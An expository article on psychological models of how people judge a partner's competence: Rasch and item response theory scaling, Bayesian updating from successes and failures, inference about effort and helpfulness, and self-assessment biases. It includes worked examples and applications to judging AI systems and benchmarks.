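# Models of how people judge a partner's competence, applied to human-AI interaction

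## What judging a partner's competence involves

A competence judgement is a person's estimate of how well a partner can perform a task or a kind of task. People who work together make these judgements constantly, for example before assigning a job or asking a classmate for help. Psychologists have built formal models of how people make them, many of which come from educational testing, and since about 2023 they have applied those models to artificial intelligence (AI) partners.

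A partner's competence is hard to judge because nobody can observe it directly. Asaba, Wu and colleagues note in *You're surprised at her success?* that people must often infer competence from successes and failures, and that the same result may indicate a strong performer in one setting and a weak one in another.

Suppose Nadia is writing a quiz about the solar system and is stuck on a question. She can ask her colleague Tom or an AI system. So far she has seen Tom answer two easy questions correctly, and the AI system answer two hard ones, one correctly and one wrongly. Which should she ask?

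In everyday talk about such a choice, people conflate five different things. The first is Tom's *actual ability*, which is how much he knows about the solar system. The second is his *performance*, which is how he did on those two questions this morning. It may overstate or understate his ability, since people make lucky guesses and lose concentration. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished an underlying capacity from its expression on one occasion, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A single test result does not establish whether a person or an AI system has a capacity. For example, a child may fail a test of reasoning about beliefs because she misunderstood the question, and a language model, an AI system that produces text, may fail the same test because it cannot put its answer in the required format.

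*Judged competence* is Nadia's estimate of how competent Tom or the AI system is. *Trust* is her willingness to be vulnerable to what a partner does, based on her beliefs about the partner's ability and aims, though theories differ on what else trust includes. *Reliance* is the act of depending on a partner, such as copying the AI system's answer into the quiz.

Any of these can change without the others changing. If Tom slept badly, his performance drops but his knowledge stays the same. If Nadia hears that he used to work at a planetarium, her judgement of his competence rises, though he hasn't changed. She may think the AI system is better informed than Tom and still not trust it, because she has doubts about the company that runs it. If Tom has gone home, she may rely on the system without trusting it.

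Judging a partner's competence is different from relying on that partner, and the difference is easy to miss in the research. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model of judged ability could help predict when people will defer to an AI system, and when they will use one too much or too little. Participants in the study estimated how many trivia questions a partner had answered correctly, but they never had to act on the partner's answers, so the study did not test whether their judgements predict reliance.

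### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch formula

Tom has the better record, two out of two against one out of two. But his questions were easier, and a sensible comparison has to take that into account. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, does so by placing performers and tasks on one scale. Each performer has a latent ability, a skill that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from results. Each question or task, which testers call an item, has a difficulty on the same scale. The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. In it the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

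p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

Here p is the probability of success, a is the performer's ability, d is the difficulty of the item, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A performer of ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

Each one-unit increase in ability relative to difficulty multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but the probability of success changes less near 0% and 100%. Raising ability from equal to the difficulty to one unit above it adds 23 percentage points. Raising it from two units above to three adds only about 7, because the performer already succeeds 88% of the time. A very easy question therefore does little to distinguish a good performer from an excellent one.

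Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the formula changes no predictions. For example, a performer at 6 who faces an item at 5 still has a 73% chance of success. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and someone has to choose one. *Scale constraints*, a teaching text Derek Briggs wrote with the AI tool Claude Code, compares this to temperature, where zero degrees Celsius and zero degrees Fahrenheit are different points and neither means "no temperature". Its worked example uses 1,000 people's answers to five questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance test. Setting the average person at 0 puts the average question at −1.47, while setting the average question at 0 puts the average person at 1.47. Either way, the average person has an 81% chance of answering the average question correctly.

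Researchers face the same choice when they use IRT to score AI systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits an IRT model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It anchors the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0, and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach in its public Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index because Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes it at that value and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Both of GPT-5's scores can be interpreted only relative to the anchors of their scales.

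Epoch AI needs two anchors because its formula also gives each benchmark a slope, which governs how quickly scores rise with ability. Stretching the whole scale and flattening the slopes to match would leave the expected scores unchanged, so the unit needs fixing as well as the zero. Slopes can differ a good deal. A model needs about 35 index points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80% on the WeirdML benchmark, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult on Epoch AI's scale. The Rasch model simplifies by giving every item the same slope, which keeps the formula to two quantities that a person might plausibly have in mind.

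### From scoring a test to describing a judge

Research on competence judgements builds on a formula for scoring test-takers. Psychologists reused the formula as a hypothesis about how someone watching a test-taker judges that person's competence.

Both uses appear in Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2023), *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others*. Participants sorted sets of 12 animal photographs by species or breed. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right and how many another person, given an invented name such as Akira, had got right. The researchers first applied the Rasch formula to the actual scores to measure how able each participant was and how difficult each set was. They then applied nearly the same formula to the estimates, with *a* standing for how able the participant believed Akira to be and *d* for how difficult the participant believed the photographs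 were for Akira. Kumar and colleagues call the first a data analysis model and the second a cognitive model, and state explicitly that the equations look alike but serve different purposes.

A scoring model would estimate Tom's knowledge from his answers, whereas a cognitive model would estimate Nadia's beliefs about Tom from her predictions about him. Tom's actual knowledge affects the cognitive model's estimate only through what Nadia has seen of it.

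A cognitive model must also allow for errors in the judge's perception. For judgements about oneself, Kumar and colleagues model perceived difficulty as a scaled and shifted version of true difficulty, plus random noise. A participant who perceives every set as one unit harder than it is will expect a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 73%. A scoring model has no term for this mistake because it doesn't represent anyone's judgement.

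The two uses also fail in different ways. A scoring model is inaccurate if one ability number per performer does not fit the scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not really capture what an AI model can do. For example, some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They accept this inaccuracy to keep the scoring model simple. A model of people's judgments is inaccurate if people do not think of a partner as having one general ability, and they may well think this way even about a partner whose results do not fit a single number. Kelly and colleagues tested whether people do so by fitting their predictions with one perceived ability and then with four, one for each trivia topic.

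A good fit shows that a person's predictions rise and fall roughly as the formula implies, but not that the person computes exponentials. The missing zero also makes the predictions ambiguous. If Nadia expects the AI system to do well, she may believe that it is very able or that these questions are easy for an AI system. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their preferred model assumes that people picture the partner as more or less able than themselves and the task as equally difficult for both, but a model with equal abilities and unequal difficulties would make similar predictions. A partner's reported "perceived ability" therefore depends partly on how much of the expected performance the researchers chose to attribute to the partner rather than the task.

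### Updating on a result

The Rasch formula predicts results from ability, whereas a judge has to infer ability from results. Most of the models assume that people do this by something close to Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The judge starts with a prior, her belief about the partner's ability before seeing any results. When she sees a result, she considers how likely it would be at each level of ability the partner might have. She then gives more credence to the levels that made the result likely and less to the others. This revised belief becomes her prior for the next result.

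A small calculation shows how this determines Nadia's choice. Suppose every partner is either strong, with ability 1, or weak, with ability −1, and Nadia initially thinks the two are equally likely. Easy questions have difficulty −2 and hard ones have difficulty 2.

- A strong partner answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time and a weak one 73% of the time. Two correct answers from Tom raise the probability that he is strong from 50% to 63%.
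- A strong partner answers a hard question correctly 27% of the time and a weak one only 5% of the time. The AI system's one success therefore counts heavily in its favour, and its one failure counts only slightly against it, since strong partners usually fail such questions too. The probability that it is strong rises to 81%.

Nadia should ask the AI system, even though its record is worse than Tom's. On a question of difficulty 0, she should expect the system to succeed 64% of the time and Tom 56% of the time.

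Which partner to choose also depends on the prior. If Nadia starts out thinking that one AI system in five is strong on astronomy, the same two answers raise her probability that this one is strong to just 52%, and Tom is the better choice. Two people with different priors can therefore see the same results, reason equally well and ask different partners. An experimenter who observes only the choice cannot tell whether it came from an unusual prior or bad reasoning.

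*Who knows what?* (Mercier, Morin and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which one informant answers an easy question correctly and the other gets a difficult one wrong. With the numbers above, the estimate of the first informant's competence would rise from 50% to 57% and that of the second would fall from 50% to 43%, so neither answer changes the estimate much.

They argue that a rational judge needs some idea of how competence produces results, including the role of luck and lapses. She must also use Bayes' rule to weigh a single result against her prior instead of taking it at face value, though an extreme result, such as success on an extremely difficult task, can still justify a large change of mind. Their model allows a range of abilities, in a bell-shaped distribution, where the example above has two. It replaces the exponential curve in the Rasch formula with one from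 the normal distribution and adds a parameter that sets how much chance affects the results.

The model assumes that the judge knows how difficult each question is. That is reasonable for trivia, where people have fairly reliable intuitions about which questions are hard, but it would be less reasonable for unfamiliar work. A person who sees a partner succeed at a task she doesn't understand has to infer both the partner's skill and the task's difficulty from that one result.

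### Judging oneself, judging others and being right

Nadia can also draw on her own experience with the questions. Researchers call a person's estimate of their own performance self-assessment and their estimate of a partner's performance other-assessment. Someone who struggled with a question has a reason to expect others to struggle with it, and when they know nothing about a partner, this may be their only evidence. Kumar and colleagues distinguish internal signals, such as how long an answer took or a feeling of knowing it, from external signals, such as feedback on one's own score or the partner's. A judge who has only signals about her own performance can at best imagine a typical member of the population. Once she sees the partner's scores, she can judge that partner in particular.

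People can overestimate their own performance while underestimating how well they did compared with others, or the reverse. Overestimation means believing that one's score is higher than it is, while overplacement means exaggerating one's advantage over someone else. Kumar and colleagues cite a trivia experiment by Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008), in which people who took hard quizzes overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to another participant. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and placed themselves 0.48 points too high.

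Bayesian updating can lead people to overestimate their own scores on a hard quiz and still believe they did worse than others. Suppose that two people each score 2, and that both had expected a typical score of 5. Each has some evidence about their own score, which pulls that estimate down to, say, 3. Each has less evidence about the other person's score, so that estimate falls only to 4. Both overestimate their own score by a point, and both believe they did a point worse than the other. This happens because people know less about others than about themselves, and it doesn't require vanity or modesty.

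Calibration is the agreement between how likely a judge thinks success is and how often it occurs. If Nadia is well calibrated, the AI system will correctly answer about 70% of the questions on which she gave it a 70% chance. A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still not know which questions to hand over, for example by saying 50% every time about a partner who is right half the time. A judge can also update faultlessly and still be badly calibrated for a long time because of a bad prior or a mistaken view of what is difficult.

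Researchers need a true success rate to check whether judgements of competence are calibrated. Mercier and colleagues got one from people's real quiz answers, which show how often someone who knew the answer to one question also knew the answer to another. A judge who has seen one correct answer is trying to predict this rate. In much of the earlier work, the people being judged were imaginary, and the experimenters decided how competent they were.

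### Where the models and the evidence come from

The formula used in this research comes from item response theory (IRT), which examiners used to compare students who had sat different exams. IRT estimates the difficulty of the exams along with the ability of the students. The work on self-assessment and on cues such as response time comes from research on metacognition, the study of how people monitor their own knowledge. Bayesian models of the observer were already common in research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and want. Kumar and colleagues point out that much of the computational work on theory of mind dealt with inferring people's goals and beliefs from their movements, and less of it with inferring how much they know.

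An earlier model from that tradition, by Shafto and colleagues (2012), describes children as deciding whom to believe by inferring both whether an informant is knowledgeable and whether the informant is helpful. It treats both properties as all-or-nothing, so it cannot predict which questions an informant will get right. Mercier and colleagues make knowledge a matter of degree, which allows such predictions, and like other later models, theirs leaves out helpfulness. This omission matters little when judging people taking a trivia quiz, who have no reason to mislead anyone, but a partner who gives advice might have a reason to.

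Most of the evidence on competence judgements comes from experiments in which people predict a partner's results. These predictions are the closest researchers can get to measuring judged competence, and they can be checked against the partner's actual results. Some studies instead ask people to rate an AI system, but ratings reflect the rater as well as the system. Others measure reliance by recording whether people take an AI system's advice, which depends on the stakes and the alternatives as much as on how capable they think the system is. Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do rather than how people judge them, so they help show whether people are likely to be right when they judge a machine by what humans find easy or hard.

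## How people infer someone's skill from success and failure

When Nadia sees a stranger answer one question, she can use the result to predict how the stranger will do on the next. Mercier and colleagues modelled this inference for trivia questions and then tested whether people's predictions follow the model. It has four parts:

1. Before any result, the judge believes that people's abilities in the subject follow a bell curve with a certain mean and variance. This is her prior.
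2. She believes that the chance of success is Φ((a − d) / n). As in the Rasch formula, a is ability and d is difficulty. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets, so the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The noise, n, sets how much luck and lapses matter. With very little noise, anyone slightly above the difficulty almost always succeeds.
3. After a result, she multiplies her credence in each level of ability by the chance of that result at that level, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.
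4. To predict a new question, she works out the chance of success at each level of ability and averages these chances, giving more weight to the levels she now finds more credible.

The researchers chose the mean, variance and noise that best reproduced participants' predictions, rather than asking participants for their priors. In the first study, these values were 0.01, 0.71 and 0.66. They describe what participants seem to have believed about the quiz-takers' abilities, which may have been spread differently in reality. Each question's difficulty comes from participants' estimates of how many people in 100 would get it right, with 0 meaning that half would.

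### What one answer is worth

Suppose Nadia's beliefs match these values and she has seen Tom answer only one question, either an easy one (difficulty −1) or a hard one (difficulty 1). Before he answers, she should give him an 83% chance of getting the easy question right and an 18% chance of getting the hard one right. The table shows what she should believe afterwards, including his chance of getting a medium question (difficulty 0) right.

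| What Nadia has seen | Estimated ability | Chance on a middling question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 | 50% |
| Tom gets the hard question right | 0.98 | 86% |
| Tom gets the easy question right | 0.21 | 58% |
| Tom gets the hard question wrong | −0.20 | 43% |
| Tom gets the easy question wrong | −0.97 | 14% |

Failing the easy question lowers the estimate almost five times as much as answering it correctly raises it. A person of ability 1 fails the easy question about once in 800 attempts, while a person of ability −1 fails it half the time, so a failure is about 400 times as likely to come from the weaker person. A success is only twice as likely to come from the stronger one. Success on the hard question raises the estimate about as much as failure on the easy one lowers it, because weaker people rarely answer the hard question correctly.

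Failing an easy question lowers the estimate this much only if lapses are rare. If lapses were more common, with a noise of 2 instead of 0.66, the estimate would fall only to about −0.36. The question must also be easy for the partner, which is safer to assume about Tom than about an AI system.

### Predicting what strangers know

*Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know* (Dubourg, Morin and Mercier, 2025) provided the data for the first study. Knowledge is nested in the sense that someone who knows an obscure fact about a subject will usually know the famous ones too. Each of the 848 American participants got 15 questions on one theme, either American history, superheroes or the solar system. They saw one question that a stranger had answered correctly, such as "How old is the Sun?", and judged, yes or no, whether the stranger had also got each of the other 14 right.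 They did this for five strangers and then took the quiz themselves.

Participants' average predictions correlated at 0.87 with the true rates in the quiz answers, such as how many of the people who knew the age of the Sun also knew the largest object in the asteroid belt. Participants did not need to know the answers to judge the questions well, and even the 30% with the lowest quiz scores estimated difficulty accurately.

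People can predict well without Bayesian reasoning, so the researchers compared their model with two shortcuts. Under the *threshold* shortcut, a judge who sees a success concludes that the person's ability is at least as high as the question's difficulty and treats every level above that as equally likely. After a failure, she does the reverse. Under the *anchor* shortcut, she places the person's ability a fixed distance above the difficulty after a success, or below it after a failure. She then expects the person to answer every question up to that level correctly and miss any harder one.

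Both shortcuts go wrong on the uninformative results in the table, Tom's success on the easy question and his failure on the hard one. The threshold judge would give him an 80% chance on the middling question after the success and 20% after the failure, while the Bayesian judge would give him 58% and 43%. With the fitted distance of about 0.6, the anchor judge places him at −0.4 after the success and 0.4 after the failure, so she rates him higher after the failure.

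The Bayesian model accounted for 90% of the variance in participants' average predictions, the threshold shortcut for 59% and the anchor shortcut for 39%. The Bayesian model fit worse when the researchers removed the noise, and worse still when they replaced the bell-shaped prior with a flat one. Participants apparently assumed that most people have middling ability, and so discounted extreme conclusions.

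Everyone in these data had answered correctly. Mercier and colleagues preregistered a second study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and showed 772 new participants a mixture of successes and failures. The Bayesian model accounted for 89% of the variance in average predictions, compared with 36% for the threshold shortcut and 56% for the anchor. Participants used failures at least as well as successes. Their average predictions matched the true rates slightly better after a failure (84% of the variance) than after a success (73%).

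The second study is more demanding because a judge could do fairly well in the first by saying yes to easy questions and no to hard ones, without learning anything from the stranger's answer. In the fitted model, changing the new question from easy to hard lowers the prediction by 65 percentage points before the judge sees any result. For a new question of medium difficulty, learning that the stranger succeeded on a hard question instead of an easy one raises the prediction by only 28 points. Once failures are included, the prediction for the same question ranges from 14% to 86% depending on the result, so a judge who ignored the result would often be badly wrong.

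### Choosing the next question

People outside experiments can often ask for more evidence. If Nadia could put one more question to Tom to find out how much he knows, she should avoid a question that he will almost certainly get right or almost certainly get wrong. For each candidate question, the model works out how far her beliefs would shift after each possible result, and weights each shift by how likely the result is:

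value = P(right) × shift if right + P(wrong) × shift if wrong

The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The value is highest when the chance of success is near 50%. Nadia should ask Tom another easy question after he fails an easy one, and another hard question after he succeeds on a hard one.

In the third study, 296 participants saw a stranger succeed or fail on one question and chose which of six others they would most like to see the stranger answer. They had a weak tendency to choose more informative questions. A rise of one standard deviation in a question's informativeness raised the odds of choosing it by 24%. Participants differed widely, and if their individual tendencies follow a bell curve, the published estimates imply that about a quarter of them leaned towards the less informative questions.

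A much simpler rule, to ask something harder after a success and something easier after a failure, predicted these choices slightly better than the model did. The researchers thought of this rule only after seeing the data. Unlike the Bayesian model, the rule does not predict that participants would choose harder questions when the one they had already seen was harder, whatever the result, as they did. The task was also a weak test of the model, because several of the six questions were often almost equally informative. For example, after a stranger correctly named the first planet of the solar system, the model gave the highest value (0.149) to asking which two planets have no moons. About a fifth of participants chose that question, while a third chose to ask for the name of the last planet, which had almost the same value (0.14).

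The study does show that people use what they have seen when they choose what to ask next. A version of the model that chose questions without using the first result did not predict participants' choices at all. But the support for Bayesian reasoning is much weaker for how people choose evidence than for how they interpret it.

### From knowledge to arithmetic

Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with mental arithmetic instead of factual knowledge. They told 224 participants whether a stranger had solved one problem within 30 seconds, then asked them to predict the stranger's results on 14 others. The Bayesian model again accounted for 89% of the variance in average predictions, compared with 39% for the threshold shortcut and 59% for the anchor.

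A second experiment told its 354 participants whether the stranger had 20 or 40 seconds per problem. Success within 20 seconds should suggest more skill than success within 40, and failure within 20 seconds should be weaker evidence of low skill. The actual results fit this pattern. Among people who had solved a given problem, those with the shorter limit had about 1.7 times the odds of solving another one, and among people who had failed, those with the shorter limit had about twice the odds. But participants' predictions barely changed with the time limit, and the small differences could have arisen by chance.

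Mercier and colleagues suggest that people rely on accuracy and difficulty and treat speed as an ambiguous clue, but the design allows another explanation. Participants predicted how the stranger would do on new problems under the same time limit, while the real results on those problems all came from people who had 40 seconds. A participant might well have thought that a stranger who succeeded in 20 seconds was more skilled, but also that the next problem would be harder to solve in 20 seconds. The first thought would raise the prediction and the second would lower it, so an unchanged prediction does not show that the participant ignored speed.

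### How close to optimal?

Mercier and colleagues conclude from the trivia studies that people approximate a rational Bayesian judge. This conclusion holds better for groups than for individuals, because each average prediction in the first study combines about 94 yes-or-no answers. If 58% of participants say that Tom will answer a question correctly, they might all be slightly confident in him, as the Bayesian judge would be. But the same result could also occur if 58% were certain that he would succeed and the rest were certain that he would fail, and then no individual participant would resemble the Bayesian judge.

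The researchers also analysed individual answers. These rose and fell with the true rates too, and the Bayesian model still beat both shortcuts when fitted to each participant separately. But the model fits individual answers much less closely than averages. The published figures for the second study imply that, with one set of beliefs for everyone, the model gave the answer a participant chose a probability of about 56% (a geometric average). The anchor gave it 54% and the threshold 52%, while chance would be 50%. When participants could differ in their priors and in how much luck they allowed for, the model's figure rose to about 65%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, since a person's yes or no to a close call is partly arbitrary, but the model still describes average judgments much better than individual ones. Estimates of difficulty show the same gap. Averaged over participants,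 they correlated with true difficulty at 0.95, but single estimates correlated at only 0.49.

High correlations are also weak evidence of good calibration. If a group overrated every stranger by 20 percentage points, its estimates would correlate with the truth as strongly as they would without that error. Mercier and colleagues treat accurate judgement and rational updating as largely separate findings, because a crude shortcut sometimes gives the right answer and perfect Bayesian updating gives wrong answers when it starts from mistaken beliefs.

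The comparison with rival explanations is fairly narrow, because both shortcuts assume that results involve no luck, which few people would believe about a quiz. The Bayesian model without noise, but with its bell-shaped prior, fitted the first study better than either shortcut and made up about two-thirds of the anchor's shortfall. A rule simpler than full Bayesian updating might therefore fit almost as well. Mercier and colleagues do not claim that people carry out the Bayesian calculation.

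The model also assumes that judges know how difficult a question is, as they usually do with trivia. Suppose Nadia cannot tell whether Tom's question was easy or hard, and thinks both equally likely. If he gets it wrong, she should conclude that it was probably hard (83%) and lower her estimate of his ability only to about −0.33, compared with −0.97 if she had known it was easy. Mercier and colleagues expect this slower learning when a result is the only clue to difficulty, but they did not test it. The model does not cover a judge who is confidently mistaken about difficulty. If Nadia mistakes a hard question for an easy one, her estimate will be −0.97 instead of −0.20, even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

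The experiments also gave participants clearer evidence than people usually get. The researchers told them whether each answer was correct, which people who don't know the subject often can't tell. They also removed the misleading clues that come with a real person. Breil and colleagues (2020) reviewed many studies and found that people judge competence partly by speech rate, which is only weakly related to it, and by eye contact, which is unrelated. In the second study, the researchers excluded 108 of 899 recruits for contradicting the result they had just seen, for example by saying that a stranger had failed a question after reading that the stranger had answered it correctly. This is a sensible attention check, but it also removes some of the people most likely to ignore evidence.

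### When the partner may not be trying

Quiz-takers presumably do their best, but in much other work a poor result may mean either that someone lacks skill or that they did not think the task was worth the effort. Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023) proposed in *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence and Effort* that people infer skill and effort together, taking into account what the person stood to gain. They tested this in three experiments with 249 participants.

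In one of them, participants watched pairs of cartoon contestants try to lift a heavy box. Lifting it takes 5 units of force, and a contestant's force is strength, from 1 to 10, multiplied by effort, from 0% to 100%. A contestant of strength 10 can lift the box at half effort, while one of strength 5 needs full effort. Each contestant tried alone, first for $10 and then for $20. Someone who fails for $10 and succeeds for $20 must have a strength of at least 5 and probably held back the first time. In that case, the first failure reveals little about strength, whereas in the trivia model every failure lowers the estimate of ability.

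The two contestants then tried to lift the box together for $20 each. Participants had to predict whether they would succeed, which means guessing how hard each would try given the other's presence. Xiang and colleagues compared three accounts of this:

- In the *solitary effort* model, each contestant tries as hard as they would alone.
- In the *compensatory effort* model, each assumes that the partner will give full effort and adds only what is missing.
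- In the *joint effort* model, each reasons about what the other will do, including what the other expects of them, and the two settle on efforts that work well together.

Two contestants who are too weak to lift the box alone may manage it together. Two people of strength 3 could do it at full effort, although neither would have any reason to try alone. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)* (Zimmerman, 2025) repeated the experiment with 50 new participants. They recognized this possibility, giving pairs who had failed every solo attempt an average 43% chance of lifting the box together. Their predictions generally rose with the number of solo successes. Only the joint effort model reproduced both patterns, as in the original study.

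The statistical test behind the 43% is easy to pass because it only checks whether the average prediction differs from zero, on a scale that doesn't go below zero. Zimmerman points out that the test cannot by itself justify the model. The overall pattern is better evidence, but the replication found an exception to it. Participants gave slightly lower odds to pairs in which one contestant had lifted the box both times than to pairs in which one had lifted it only for $20. Zimmerman suggests that a modified joint effort model, which Xiang and colleagues described in their supplement, might explain this. In a talk on the same work, *Thinking About Collaborators* (2025), he adds that participants only watched other people collaborate and never worked with the contestants themselves.

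Performers may also adjust their effort because someone is watching. Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg (2026) developed a Bayesian account of self-handicapping, in which people make their own success less likely so that failing will reflect less badly on their ability. A student who goes out the night before an exam has an excuse if she fails and looks especially capable if she passes. An observer who ignores the possibility of self-handicapping will misread both results. The observers in this model infer competence from whether someone passes a whole test, whereas Mercier and colleagues' judges learn from single answers.

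### Competence that grows with practice

All these inferences treat ability as fixed while the judge is learning about it. But people improve with practice, so someone choosing a partner for a long project may do better with a quick learner than with the person who is most skilled today. In *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration*, Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2024) studied such choices in four experiments with 396 participants, who decided which simulated collaborators to recruit or train.

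A model that plans ahead, weighing what the finished team will achieve against the costs of hiring and training, predicted participants' decisions best. It did better than models that pick whoever is most competent now or whoever would gain most from the next training session. Participants seem to have taken into account that someone who improves quickly may still never become good enough for the job.

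*Training collaborators for effective division of labor* extends the finding to teams with different roles. In three experiments, 600 participants trained two military teams to defend against land and air attacks, and then assigned each team to a role. Participants trained each team for the role they expected it to fill. A planning model again did better than simpler rules, including training the teams equally or aiming to make them versatile.

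In these experiments, participants knew how competent the collaborators were at the start and what training the collaborators could get. The results therefore show that people can take a collaborator's changing ability into account when planning, but not how well they infer that ability from successes and failures. Inferring it is harder, because a collaborator who fails and then succeeds may have improved, tried harder the second time or been lucky.

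### When the partner may not be helpful

A partner who gives a wrong answer may not know the right one, or may know it and prefer not to share it. The model by Shafto and colleagues allows for both by estimating the true answer together with the partner's knowledge and helpfulness. It assumes that a knowledgeable partner believes the truth and an ignorant one picks an answer at random.

An example shows how these inferences interact. Suppose Nadia asks a stranger questions with four possible answers each, and later checks the answers. At first, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the stranger is knowledgeable and, independently, a 50% chance that the stranger is helpful. Suppose also that an unhelpful person who knows the answer always gives a wrong one.

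If the first answer is wrong, the stranger cannot be both knowledgeable and helpful. The probability that the stranger is knowledgeable falls from 50% to 40%, and the probability that the stranger is helpful from 50% to 30%. If the next two answers are also wrong, the probability that the stranger is helpful falls to 23%, but the probability that the stranger is knowledgeable rises to 54%. It rises because someone guessing at random would get all three questions wrong only 42% of the time, while someone who knew the answers and wanted to mislead Nadia would do so every time. In a model that estimates only ability, three wrong answers could never raise her estimate of the stranger's knowledge.

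In experiments where some informants were right more often than others, Shafto and colleagues' model matched young children's choices about whom to believe.

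## How people learn what a particular person can do

People judging a partner have often tried the task themselves. In *The Projective Way of Knowing*, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued that people form their idea of what a particular person knows largely by assuming that others know what they know. If Nadia knows which planet is the largest, for example, she will probably assume that Tom knows it too. Nickerson considers this assumption generally useful, but people often make it uncritically and then credit others with more knowledge than those people have.

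The assumption gives Nadia a starting point before she has seen Tom answer anything. As she sees his results, she has to work out how much he differs from her.

### The curse of knowledge

Learning the answers to a quiz can make it harder to guess what beginners know, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, observed it while people were learning. In their first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times, answering them, seeing the correct answers, and estimating what percentage of other students would know each answer without studying it. An earlier group of 100 students had supplied the true percentages, which averaged 44%.

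Over the three rounds, the students' own accuracy rose from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate for other students rose from 53% to 57%. They also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the true percentages fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Most of the overestimation appeared in the first round, when students had seen each answer only once, and further learning added a little to it.

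In a second experiment, the students never saw the answers to half of the questions. Their overestimation did not grow for those questions, but they were worse at judging which ones were hard. Seeing an answer evidently helps people judge difficulty. For example, an unfamiliar answer is a clue that few people know it.

One explanation of the curse of knowledge is that people cannot set their own knowledge aside. Tullis and Feder argue instead that people have no better basis for judging what others know. As the students learned the answers, their own success and speed became poorer guides to what beginners knew. The students relied on these cues less, but had no other good evidence to replace them.

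The main support for this argument is their fourth experiment, in which 352 participants studied some answers up to three times and others not at all. About half then answered each question before estimating how many others would know it, while the rest gave all their estimates first. Those who estimated first relied less on their own experience, but their estimates were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.47 with the truth, against 0.48). This evidence is weaker than it appears, because both groups still relied too much on their experience. Those who answered first gave it a weight of 0.55 and those who estimated first gave it 0.48, when its actual relationship to difficulty justified about 0.35. Estimating first removed less than half of the excess, so people might still become more accurate if they gave their own experience the right weight.

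### Why people rank themselves high on easy tasks and low on hard ones

Having little evidence about others can also explain why people rank themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, observed this pattern in 82 students, whose scores averaged 8.86 out of 10 on the easy quizzes and 0.71 on the hard ones.

The model behind this explanation splits a person's score into the average score on the quiz and the amount by which this person does better or worse than average. After the quiz, she has a gut feeling about her own score, which may be wrong. She is therefore uncertain about three things: how easy the quiz is for everyone (with variance vS), how much individuals differ (vL) and how far her gut feeling is off (vE). Her best estimates are weighted averages of the score she expected before the quiz and the score her gut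 feeling suggests:

own score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × gut feeling, where w = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

another's score = u × expected score + (1 − u) × gut feeling, where u = (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE)

The weight u is larger than w because a surprisingly good result may be due to an easy quiz or to her own skill or luck, and only an easy quiz would help anyone else. (The article prints the second weight in its formula for a person's own score, but the first is the one that follows from its assumptions.)

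Suppose Nadia expects a score of 5, and that vS is 4 while vL and vE are both 2. Then w is 1/4 and u is 1/2. If the quiz is so easy that everyone scores 9, and her gut feeling is right, she will estimate 8 for herself and 7 for Tom. If it is so hard that everyone scores 1, she will estimate 2 for herself and 3 for Tom. She ranks herself wrongly both times, even though she makes the best use of her evidence. Learning her own score would not fully correct the error. If she learned that she had scored 9, she would still expect Tom to score only 7.7.

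Moore and Healy's explanation requires only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they have seen, and that people know more about themselves than about others. Moore and Healy do not claim that people apply Bayes' rule exactly.

Later tests gave the theory mixed support. In four experiments, Grieco and Hogarth found that it predicted people's estimates of their own scores but did less well at predicting how they ranked themselves. People showed no general tendency to rank themselves too high, and they were extremely underconfident when they had to choose between several alternatives. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, built stricter tests from a formal Bayesian model and still found that people ranked themselves too high on easy quizzes. Imperfect information is enough to produce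 the kind of ranking errors Moore and Healy describe, but it is probably not the only cause.

### Errors about oneself

If people judge others by their own experience, their mistakes about themselves will affect their judgements of others. The best-known pattern of such mistakes is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst on a test misjudge their own scores the most. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) shows that two mechanisms could produce it, separately or together. People may start with similar beliefs about their ability, which raise poor performers' estimates of their own scores. Poor performers may also be worse at telling which of their answers are right, and so learn less about their ability from taking the test.

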